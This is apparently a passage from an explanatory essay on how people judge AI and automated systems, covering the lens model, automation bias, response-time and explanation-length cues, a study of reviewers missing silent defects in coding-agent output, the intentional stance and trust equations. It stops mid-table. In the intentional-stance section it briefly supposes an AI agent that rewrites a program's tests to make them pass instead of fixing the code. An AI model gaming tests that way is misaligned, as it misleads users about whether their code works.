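- Rs, consistency, is how closely a fixed weighting of the cues reproduces the person's own judgements.
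- G, matching, is the correlation between the predictions of those two weightings.
- C is the correlation between what the two weightings leave unexplained. It can differ from zero if, for example, the judge uses a cue that the researcher left out.

Suppose a reviewer judges whether an AI agent's code is correct by looking at the results of thorough tests and the polish of the agent's explanation. Polish is a weak cue, but it is vivid because the reviewer reads the explanation first. In the invented numbers below, the two cues are unrelated and C is zero.

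| | Actual relation to correctness | Careful reviewer's weight | Impressed reviewer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Polish of the explanation | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With unrelated cues, Re is the square root of 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.82. Rs is also 0.82 for both reviewers, so they are equally consistent, and Re × Rs is 0.68. The careful reviewer's weights match reality, so G is 1 and accuracy is 0.68. For the impressed reviewer, G is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.68, or 0.47, and accuracy is 0.32. If the impressed reviewer became perfectly consistent, their accuracy would rise only to 0.39, because their weights would still be wrong.

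Karelaia and Hogarth pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 lens model papers and found a mean accuracy of 0.55, with predictability of 0.79, consistency of 0.80 and matching of 0.81. Matching was 0.88 with two or three cues but 0.71 with more than three. People were no less consistent with more cues, so their difficulty was in finding the right weights.

The equation describes a person's answers, not the thinking behind them. A reviewer who traced the code line by line would probably agree with the test results most of the time, so the analysis would give test results a heavy weight even if the reviewer had never looked at them. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that someone relied on cues instead of an explicit model. Experiments that change only one cue provide better evidence.

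### Applying the lens to AI

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) bases its Trustworthiness Assessment Model on the lens model. Users cannot observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which are properties of the system and its surroundings. Whether perceived trustworthiness matches actual trustworthiness depends on the relevance and availability of the cues, and on whether the user detects them and uses them well.

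| Condition | How a judgement can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The user goes by the popularity of the brand, which is only weakly related to how well the system works |
| Availability | The quality of the training data matters, but the user has no access to information about it |
| Detection | The information is there, but behind a link that is hard to see |
| Utilisation | The user knows the results of large-scale tests but gives more weight to a few personal experiences |

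In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on the user. An aid that makes the right diagnosis 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice, but not for an expert who does better alone. At the model's second level, one person's judgement becomes a cue for the next. A colleague's recommendation or a certifier's label can be useful, but it can also spread a mistake to people who have never used the system.

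Attention matters most for detection. Schlicker and her co-authors list attentional capacity and time pressure among the factors that may affect which cues a person picks up. A busy user is presumably more likely to notice a confident first sentence than a table of test results on another page. The model is conceptual, and the paper includes no original experiment. The model is most useful for locating a failure, since adding information to a display won't help someone who already saw the relevant cue but gave it the wrong weight.

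### Mistakes on easy tasks

When a person fails at something simple, others reasonably doubt that they can do something hard. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues tested in 2006 whether people judge automation the same way. In their first experiment, participants looked for targets with an automated aid that missed targets either only on easy trials or only on difficult ones. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. The second experiment added false alarms, which had similar effects.

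Their inference was wrong because the aid's errors did not match what people find difficult. In the first experiment, an aid that missed only easy targets performed best on hard ones. Anyone who tracked its accuracy separately on easy and hard trials could have discovered this without knowing how it detected targets.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar mistake with a language model. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), they gave people mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard humans found them. People still relied heavily on how hard the problems were for humans to predict which ones ChatGPT would get right, and they could keep doing so after many observations of its performance. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. When they made the system seem less human, fewer people adopted it where they should not have. Current models are far more capable than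 the ChatGPT of 2024, but because the finding is about how people predict, it would apply to any system whose failures don't match what humans find hard.

Human projection is sensible when judging people. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues in which people saw how a person or a language model did on one task, then guessed how they would do on another. They guessed well for people but poorly for language models. Projection can also work for some machines, such as software that recognises objects in images. Poor light, motion blur, small size and partial concealment make objects harder to recognise for both the software and people. According to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people can often predict how such a system will misclassify an image, though it also makes mistakes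 that baffle them.

More recent work suggests that people don't always give more weight to an AI's mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with each success earning them $0.50. If their bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they paid that price instead of their bid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

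People who had seen one failure bid an average of $0.27, compared with $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Those who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid $0.23, compared with $0.25 for complex diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a questionnaire given before and after the task showed that failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI slightly more than failures on complex ones.

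Anthis and his co-authors suggest that people can accept an odd pattern of failures if the pattern is clear, as they accept a calculator that can multiply but not talk. In this experiment the pattern was easy to spot because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. Participants in the 2006 study also had more reason to take offence at an easy miss, because they were looking for the same targets and could presumably see the ones the system missed. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams might also bid less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the mean bid unchanged.

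The bids also responded weakly to the number of failures, the most relevant cue. If only the tool's record mattered, a chance to use it would be worth about $0.45 after one failure in ten and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by six cents. Some caution after a single failure was reasonable, because participants had to write the descriptions themselves and might do it badly.

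### How long an answer takes

Almost any user can observe how long a system takes to respond. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) found that people interpret response time in opposite ways for humans and algorithms. In one of its seven studies, 486 people imagined working as sales officers and received sales forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. Each forecast came with a description of the response time, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", and participants rated the forecast's accuracy from 1 to 7.

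| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Participants thought that a slow forecast had taken more effort, whether a person or an algorithm made it. But 81% of them considered forecasting difficult for a person, while 79% considered it easy for an algorithm. They saw effort on a difficult job as diligence, so it raised their opinion of the colleague's forecast but not of the algorithm's. In two further experiments, people learned that some predictions were very difficult because little information was available. They then rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, in much the same way for people and algorithms.

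The slow algorithm scored only about a fifth of a point lower here on a seven-point scale, but the gap can grow with experience. In another study, 236 people judged an algorithm's forecasts for 12 football matches, with each person seeing only quick forecasts or only slow ones. The slow forecasts scored 0.44 points lower on the first match and 0.78 lower on the last, although participants never found out who won and so learned nothing about the algorithm's accuracy. Participants in these studies read about the delays instead of experiencing them, and an actual wait might annoy people or give them time to think.

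*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) takes a more favourable view of delay, possibly because delay gives users time to think. It suggests that slowing an algorithm down might be worthwhile when the algorithm helps with a decision as serious as parole. This differs from the effect Efendić and his co-authors studied, because users benefit from the pause without treating it as evidence. *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, a Neuroscience News article, describes a newer study that raises the opposite concern, that people who equate a longer wait with higher quality will trust slow systems too much. People may now see the work of current AI systems as difficult, and Efendić's explanation predicts that they would then judge slower systems more favourably.

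In these results, relying on a cue also involved using a kind of model. Participants interpreted a delay using a simple theory about effort and difficulty, so they were reasoning about causes. But the theory was about algorithms in general, and they could not learn the particular algorithm's rules from it. *Trustworthy enough?*, an interview study by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues on medical agents based on language models, similarly found that people's assessments differed partly because they held different naive theories and used different strategies for detecting and using cues.

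### Length and confidence

People also treat a long, assured explanation as a sign that an answer is accurate. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then adjusted the explanations so that their wording reflected the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers had already been relying on the tone of the explanation, and it became a better cue once it varied with the model's chance of being right. The same cue can thus be almost useless in one version of a system and useful in the next, and users can't tell from the system's appearance which version they have. A reasoning trace may persuade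 people in a similar way, because it is long and appears to show effort.

### The system's answer as a cue

The most convenient cue is often the system's own output. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described people who used an automated aid's output in place of their own search for information, and called this automation bias. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not point it out, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it.

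Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of a tool that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss a target they would have found without the tool. The operator could be looking at the screen the whole time, so the error is not necessarily due to complacency, the common explanation, which concerns how often a person checks. It may instead reflect automation bias, which concerns what a person accepts as evidence. In lens model terms, the operator gives the missing highlight a lot of weight and the blip itself very little.

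Relying heavily on an aid's output is correct if the aid is usually right and the person is usually worse. It becomes a bias when people ignore evidence that should change their minds. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system, and let them revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were further from fair if the score was labelled as AI-generated, by 22% according to PsyPost. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

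Only the label differed, so the teachers must have used it as a cue. A general habit of deferring to machines doesn't explain the result, because they would then have left the lenient scores uncorrected too. Perhaps they found it plausible that a machine would be strict and consistent, and so took a harsh AI score as a sign that they had missed something.

People can also give a system's answer too little weight. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, write that operators of traditional automation commonly resolved disagreements with it by ignoring it and returning to their own judgement. They use the lens model to describe conflicts between a person and an AI system the person regards as a tool, in which the two may analyse the same evidence differently. A single failure can quickly change how much weight people give a system's answers. Reichenbach,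 Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that identified faults, and found that the aid's failures affected their trust, complacency and automation bias more than its correct recommendations did.

### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examines how people go wrong when every obvious cue is favourable. In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible defect, which made automatic checks fail with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which violated a written requirement but did not make the checks fail. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

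In one task, the program had to calculate a gym member's balance from charges and refunds. It silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance when it should have been zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident about their failures as about their successes. In the researchers' breakdown of the 71 cases, few participants had simply accepted the code.

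| Step reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two successes did not involve a targeted check. People failed most often at the second step, where they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One participant ran the available tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, tested this and found the fault. In five cases, people had evidence of a defect on the screen but did not understand it.

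A generic check adds one more favourable cue. For a targeted check, the person must work out what the program should do in a case nobody has tried. That takes an explicit model of the program, but not of the agent that wrote it. The results by experience fit this account. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing the work also helped the pilots who could explain an overshoot because they could have caused one by hand.

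People also spent longer on the tasks where they dealt with the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), and they spent a larger share of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference overstates how much more carefully they looked.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came in the next task, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. However, the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the effect of a failure had merely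 worn off, the six people should have fallen back to about 39%, so their much lower rate suggests that chance, or something about those six, explains part of the gap.

Another kind of feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants saw how their first solutions had performed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before this and 51% afterwards. In the second half they recognised the defect more often, though they were no more likely to do extra checking. They had also had more practice by then, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks barely changed.

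### When cues are good enough

Relying on passed checks may be more reasonable in ordinary use than it was in this experiment. Brunswik argued that experiments should present cues as they occur in the judge's normal surroundings, which he called representative design. Here, half of the programs that passed the checks at the first attempt were defective. If only one in 50 were defective, accepting every program that passed would be right 98% of the time, and thinking about each one for several minutes might not be worthwhile. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more when it mattered. In interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, people also described deciding how much to check based on the stakes and the time they had.

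People probably rely on cues more when they have other things to do, because noticing a failed check takes much less working memory than working out an untested case. The experiments by Efendić, Anthis, Dissanayake and their co-authors don't test this, because none included a competing task.

Whether a cue is worth using to save attention depends on what produces it. Faults cause crashes, so a crash is strong evidence of a fault, though the absence of a crash is much weaker evidence that a program works. Other cues are valid only because of who normally produces them. A person who writes a clear, detailed explanation of a piece of code usually had to understand the code first. A language model can write an equally clear explanation of code that is wrong, so clarity becomes a much weaker sign of understanding. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) uses the term "prominent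 irrelevant trustworthiness cues" for features that affect people's trust without reflecting how much trust a system deserves. A human-like appearance can be one of them, because a designer can add it to any system, regardless of quality.

Of the two imaginary reviewers, the impressed one loses more accuracy when the polish of an explanation stops predicting whether the code is correct. Suppose that polish still varies, but its true relation to correctness falls from 0.2 to zero. The careful reviewer's accuracy drops only slightly, from 0.68 to 0.64, while the impressed reviewer's halves, from 0.32 to 0.16. Neither would notice any change in the explanations, and if they seldom find out which code was wrong, they won't learn to correct the weight they give to polish.

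Telling people which cues to use can correct the weight they give each one. Karelaia and Hogarth found that, in studies of learning, the most effective feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue is related to the truth. Madhavan and her co-authors likewise recommended telling operators about the specific limits of an aid. A reviewer who learns that an agent's long explanations are no more accurate than its short ones has only one fact to remember, and can use it while busy with something else, even though it doesn't explain how the agent works.

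## Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and goals

People who can't explain how a machine works can often predict what it will do by treating it as a rational agent, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. They work out what the machine should believe, given what it can detect, and what it should want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and goals. This can work even if the machine has no mind.

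Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the physical stance and the design stance. *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) illustrates the physical stance with someone who predicts the path of a kicked ball from the laws of physics. For the design stance, it gives the example of a driver who expects a car to stop when they press the brake, because its makers designed it to.

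### A chess program's reasons

Suppose someone playing against a chess program leaves their queen where the program's bishop can safely take it. They can predict at once that the program will take the queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. To predict this from the program's design, they would need to know how it scores positions and how far ahead it searches, then repeat a calculation that may cover millions of positions. The intentional stance takes one step and works equally well for a program built on quite different principles.

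A correct prediction in an unfamiliar situation shows that someone has gone beyond the system's past behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they have an explicit model of its mechanism. The chess player can predict a move in a new position without knowing any of the program's internal rules, by asking what would be sensible. To tell whether someone is using a model of the mechanism or asking what would be sensible, an experimenter needs a case in which the mechanism leads the system to do something that isn't sensible.

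People can misread a machine's behavior when they assume it has a good reason for what it does. For example, an older chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may give up a pawn just to delay losing a rook, because the delay pushes that loss past the last move it examines. An opponent who assumes the program had a good reason will look for a trap, while one who knows about the search limit will take the pawn and then the rook.

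The stance also misleads people who attribute the wrong goal. A user who tells an AI agent to make a program's failing tests pass may assume that it wants working code and expect it to repair the program. If it rewrites the tests instead, the user can then decide that it only wanted the tests to pass. Almost any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and goals, so the stance is much better for explaining what a system has done than for choosing which goal to assume beforehand.

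Treating the autopilot as if it had beliefs could still have helped the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. It steered correctly for the position the receiver gave, but the ship was somewhere else. In Dennett's terms, the autopilot had a false belief about its position. An officer who asked where the autopilot believed the ship was, and on what evidence, would have had a reason to check the receiver. But the officer would also have had to keep that believed position separate from the real one while doing everything else on the bridge.

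### Keeping someone else's beliefs in mind

Theory of mind, or mindreading, is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Most research on whether it takes attention is about people's judgements of other people.

If a colleague asks for the smallest cup on the table, but a box blocks their view of the smallest one, they must mean another cup. The listener has to set aside their own knowledge to realise this. *Reflexively mindblind* (Lin, Keysar and Epley, 2010) reports two experiments on how people follow a speaker's instructions. People used their own knowledge automatically, but needed effort to take the speaker's intention into account. They were worse at this if they had less working memory capacity, or if a second task demanded their attention.

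People might sometimes track others' beliefs without deliberate effort. In *Cognitive Load Disrupts Implicit Theory-of-Mind Processing*, Schneider, Lam and colleagues (2012) looked for such tracking in eye movements. Participants watched films in which a puppet hid a ball in one of two boxes while a woman looked on. In half of the key films, the puppet moved the ball after she left the room, so she returned with a false belief about where it was. The participants' only task with the films was to press a button whenever she waved at the puppet, and nobody asked them about her beliefs.

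| Second task (18 people each) | Looked longer at the empty box when the woman thought the ball was there | Looked more at the box with the ball |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Hearing letters, with no need to respond | No | Yes |
| Counting certain repeated letters | No | No |

Just hearing the letters was enough to remove the sign of belief tracking. All three groups looked at the boxes for about the same share of the time, so the load seems to have changed what people took in, or how they used it.

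That result now looks fragile. Kulke, von Duhn and colleagues (2018), in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?*, repeated the version without a second task and analysed data from 108 adults. The woman's belief affected where they looked, but the difference was at the box with the ball, not the empty one. Only one of the study's four eye-movement tasks reliably reproduced the original result, and even that one failed once the researchers removed confounding features. Dana Schneider, who led the 2012 experiment, co-wrote the study. If the effect is hard to find in people with nothing else to do, its absence in two groups of 18 doing a second task is weak evidence about the effect of load.

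Researchers still disagree about how much eye movements reveal. *Evaluative contexts facilitate implicit mentalizing* maintains that tasks measuring them can reliably detect implicit mindreading in adults. The evidence is better for a simpler distinction, between someone who knows a fact and someone who doesn't. Jaffe-Dax, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, found clear evidence of this distinction in the eye movements of 703 adults. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* also traces most of the replicable evidence to tests of states such as knowing, which, unlike believing, require the thing to be true. Someone monitoring an automated system often only has to tell knowledge from ignorance, for instance to realise that a car has not detected the bag in front of it.

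Mental load impairs deliberate judgements more consistently. In the review *Social Working Memory*, Meyer and Lieberman (2012) describe several studies in which a second task made people less accurate about others' mental states. People also made more errors when beliefs were more deeply nested, as in what Bob thinks John knew about what Mary wanted. In one brain-imaging study, people judged characters' intentions while remembering a string of digits. A complex string reduced activity in regions that usually respond when people think about minds. Meyer and Lieberman suggest that remembering digits may draw attention away from social reasoning, as well as using up memory capacity that both tasks need. Remembering a new radio frequency could impair a pilot's reasoning in either way.

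### One system or two

In 2009, Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two mindreading systems. In the theory, as Low, Apperly and colleagues describe it in *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults* (2016), one system is quick, largely automatic and already present in infants. It tracks simple relations between an agent and the things around them, such as where they last saw a ball. The other develops later, is slow and requires a lot of attention, but it can also represent how the agent sees a thing.

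Low and his co-authors support the theory with tasks on which the quick system should fail. Adults are slower to report how many dots they can see on a wall when a figure in the picture can see only some of them, so they seem to register the figure's view even when they don't need to. They are not slowed when a numeral looks like a 6 from their side and a 9 from the other. In another task, an onlooker could mistake a robot with one red side and one blue side for two different robots. Most adults said correctly where the onlooker would search, but their eyes went to the wrong box.

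The quick system was supposed to work independently of working memory, so the 2012 load experiment was hard to reconcile with the theory. Low and his co-authors now accept that parts of the system "may place some demands on working memory". This is reasonable, but it makes load a weaker test of the theory, because a second task could then impair both systems.

In *Spontaneous Mindreading*, Evan Westra argues that a mental process can be both fast and flexible. He points out that vision is both, since stored concepts begin to influence what people see within about a tenth of a second. He argues that judging what others see is also fast and flexible, citing evidence that people quickly draw on their goals and background knowledge when the context calls for it.

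The dispute affects how much a supervisor could be expected to understand at a glance. On the two-system theory, someone supervising a drone might register immediately that it has not detected a crane, but would need time and attention to understand that it has detected the crane and classified it as a building. Westra's account allows that an experienced supervisor could understand both quickly. Mindreading would still take some effort, because he thinks it involves coordinating attention with other mental processes.

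### Robots under load

Experiments by Spatola and his co-authors suggest that busy people are more likely to describe robots in mental rather than mechanical terms, even if they are worse at using other people's mental states. The researchers showed participants sets of three pictures of iCub, a humanoid robot, and asked them to choose between two descriptions. For example, iCub either "tracked the girl's hand movements" or "understood that the girl wants the ball".

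In three of the four experiments, each with 72 participants, people also had to remember a simple or complex pattern of black and white squares. The table shows how much faster they chose the mental description than the mechanical one.

| When people had to remember the pattern | Simple pattern | Complex pattern |
|---|---|---|
| While viewing the robot and choosing | 0.07 seconds (not significant) | 0.21 seconds |
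| Only while choosing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Only while viewing the robot | 0.04 seconds (not significant) | 0.40 seconds |

Spatola and colleagues conclude that people interpret a robot's actions in mental terms by default, and need spare attention to replace that interpretation with a mechanical one. They think cognitive load matters most while people are first making sense of the scene. An earlier paper, *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*, reached a similar conclusion from three experiments in which a robot watched people work.

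The speed difference is less impressive than it sounds. The response keys worked only after three seconds, so some people had probably decided before timing began. The complex pattern made no detectable difference to the share of mental descriptions people chose in two of the experiments and raised it slightly in the third. There, the effect on speed also disappeared when the analysis accounted for people's choices.

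Other results don't fit a strong default of treating machines as if they had beliefs and goals. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes a brain-imaging study in which regions associated with mindreading responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. In *Effects of Cognitive Load Variation on Anthropomorphism*, Rais, Kühnlenz and Kühnlenz had 32 people pass a Lego brick back and forth with a robot arm, with and without having to remember an eight-digit number. When they had to remember the number, participants who reported more mental load also rated the arm as more sociable and more animate. But load did not correlate with ratings of agency, the scale closest to having beliefs and intentions. The correlations with sociability and animacy are also weak evidence, since people who found the task taxing may simply use questionnaires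 differently.

*I See What You Mean* draws a distinction that may explain why load could hinder mindreading of people but speed up mental descriptions of robots. Treating something as the kind of thing that has intentions is different from working out which intentions or beliefs it has. Lin's participants had to do the second, but Spatola's only had to do the first because the experimenters had written the descriptions for them.

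If that is right, busy people may be quick to treat a machine as an agent but poor at working out what it has and hasn't registered. Suppose a robot sees someone put a ball in the left box, and someone then moves the ball to the right box while the robot's camera is off. A distracted observer might readily say that the robot wants the ball, but predict that it will reach into the right box because the observer knows the ball is there. This account of observers is an inference, because it combines two lines of research that used different tasks. Extending it to an AI agent that edits code requires a further inference, since a coding agent lacks iCub's face and hands.

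### Videos about language models

What people hear about a system can also affect how much of a mind they think it has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos, each under five minutes, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with intentions of their own. In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

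| Type of capacity | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing or remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including holding beliefs and having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. The overall effect persisted when the researchers left out five capacities the video had mentioned, so people were not only repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these ratings. The effect of the companion video appeared again in a second study, with 604 people in August 2025.

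Even after the companion video, people rated language models low on the group of capacities that included beliefs and intentions, though they were much more willing to say that a model knows things. They may still take the intentional stance, because the questionnaire measured what people think a language model is, which may differ from how they predict what it will do. A chess player, for example, can predict a program's next move by asking what it wants, even while denying that it wants anything.

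Attributing more mind to language models did not lead people to trust them more. People who had watched the companion video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for those who had watched the tool video. In the second study, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, half of whose answers contradicted themselves. Participants read, for example, that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the area had completely banned diving. Those who had watched the machine video were less likely to go along with such answers. Perhaps thinking about how a model generates text made them readier to see a contradiction as a fault. Readers who expect a system to have good reasons may instead supply those reasons themselves, as with the chess program's pawn.

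Chen and colleagues gave participants no competing task and questioned them soon after the video, so the study doesn't show whether a busy user would remember the machine video's lesson a week later.

### Theory of machine

People also have beliefs about how algorithms reach their answers. The researcher Jennifer Logg calls these beliefs a theory of machine, by analogy with theory of mind. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article for general readers, describes them as beliefs about how intelligent systems work, what information they use, what they can and can't do, and how they might behave in future.

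Someone's theory of machine can differ sharply from their theory of mind. The people who thought slowness was a good sign in a colleague's forecast but a slightly bad sign in an algorithm's were applying a different theory to each. Those who expected ChatGPT to struggle with whatever humans find hard were instead relying on what they knew about people when they needed a theory of machine.

Because a theory of machine covers a whole class of systems, it can be wrong about a new kind. "Computers don't make arithmetic mistakes" was a good rule for pocket calculators, but a user who applies it to a language model may skip a necessary check. Similarly, a person who has learned that one chatbot can't look things up may doubt another that can. Tobias Rebholz has proposed a "Theory of Machine 2.0", which would compare people's beliefs about different AI systems, not only their beliefs about AI and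 humans.

It is hard to show that people use such beliefs when they decide whether to take advice. In a 2024 experiment that In-Mind describes, Rebholz and two colleagues asked people to make numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. People gave the advice more weight when they had an explanation or could request it, and less when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor. They may have been revising a theory of how ChatGPT reaches its estimates. But they could also have treated a doubtful-sounding explanation as a cue to discount the advice, without any idea of how ChatGPT produced the number.

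## Trust as a summary of past behaviour

People usually have an opinion about whether they can count on a system, even when they can't explain how it reaches its output. That opinion is a form of trust, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for users to understand completely. A pilot can't trace every calculation a flight computer makes, but can leave it in charge because it has worked well so far.

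Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can have one without the other. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust helps shape what the person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

### Three bases and three routes

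People can trust automation on three kinds of grounds, which Lee and See took from work by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992.

| Basis | What it concerns | Example from a descent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the automation does and how well | The autopilot has levelled off correctly on every flight this month |
| Process | How it works | It compares the altitude with the target and starts to level off in good time |
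| Purpose | Why its designers built it | They meant it for descents like this one |

People can use a system's past performance to predict what it will do without a model of how it works. They can learn its purpose from a manual or a salesperson. Only trust based on process calls for an explicit model, but people can also judge a process by how it looks. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, had 80 people search a grid for odd circles alongside a software helper. Some helpers swept the grid row by row, some wandered at random, and some went straight to each odd circle, which looked much like wandering. An earlier analysis by two of the researchers had found that people gave higher trust ratings to helpers whose movements were easier to follow. An orderly path suggests a sensible method, but in this task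 a helper that seemed to wander could be the one that had the location of every odd circle.

Bonnie Muir had predicted that people would first trust automation because it was predictable, and only later develop a more general faith in it. She and Moray found the reverse in 1996. The operators in their study had read a description of what the automation was for, so they had a reason for faith before seeing it operate. Lee and See concluded that people base their trust on whatever information they have at the time, rather than moving through a sequence of stages.

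Lee and See also described three routes by which such information becomes trust. The analytic route, in which a person reasons about the automation, takes the most attention. They compared it to Rasmussen's knowledge level, where people use a mental model. But the analytic route also covers estimating the odds from a record of past results, which someone can do carefully without knowing anything about the mechanism.

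The analogical route takes less attention. The person puts the system in a familiar category, or goes by its reputation, and trusts it accordingly. In a 1995 study by Bliss and colleagues, people responded more slowly to an alarm that had given false warnings, but not if they had heard gossip that its false-alarm rate was lower than it was.

The affective route is emotional and takes the least deliberate thought. An operator feels uneasy when a machine does something unexpected, and the unease draws attention to it. Lee and See considered this route the most influential, and thought that feelings affect analysis more than analysis affects feelings. But much of their evidence comes from outside automation. In one gambling experiment, healthy people began to sweat before risky choices, and to avoid them, when they could not yet say which choices were risky. A pilot's unease may plausibly work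 the same way, but the card game involved no second task and no mechanism to understand.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray measured how trust changes from one trial to the next. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants did ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. Dekarske and colleagues report that one fault lasted for a single trial and the other for all of a day's trials.

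The equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings appears in Raeth and Reising (1998), *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that both men reviewed. With its constants multiplied out, it is:

T(t) = 0.57 × T(t−1) − 0.74 × F(t) + 0.296 × F(t−1) + 0.062 × P(t) − 0.013 × P(t−1)

- T is trust, from 1 to 10, on the current trial (t) or the one before (t−1).
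- F is the size of the fault, coded from 1, when the pump is off its setting by an average of 15%, to 4, when it is off by 35%. It is zero when there is no fault.
- P is performance, the output of the operator and automation together as a percentage of the best possible.

Suppose the plant runs steadily at 80%. Trust settles at 9.1, the level at which the equation leaves it unchanged from one trial to the next. Then a pump develops a fault of size 4, and output falls to 60% until someone repairs the pump. The table shows how trust changes when the fault lasts one trial and when it lasts five.

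| Trial | Fault on trial 1 only | Fault on trials 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 9.1 | 9.1 |
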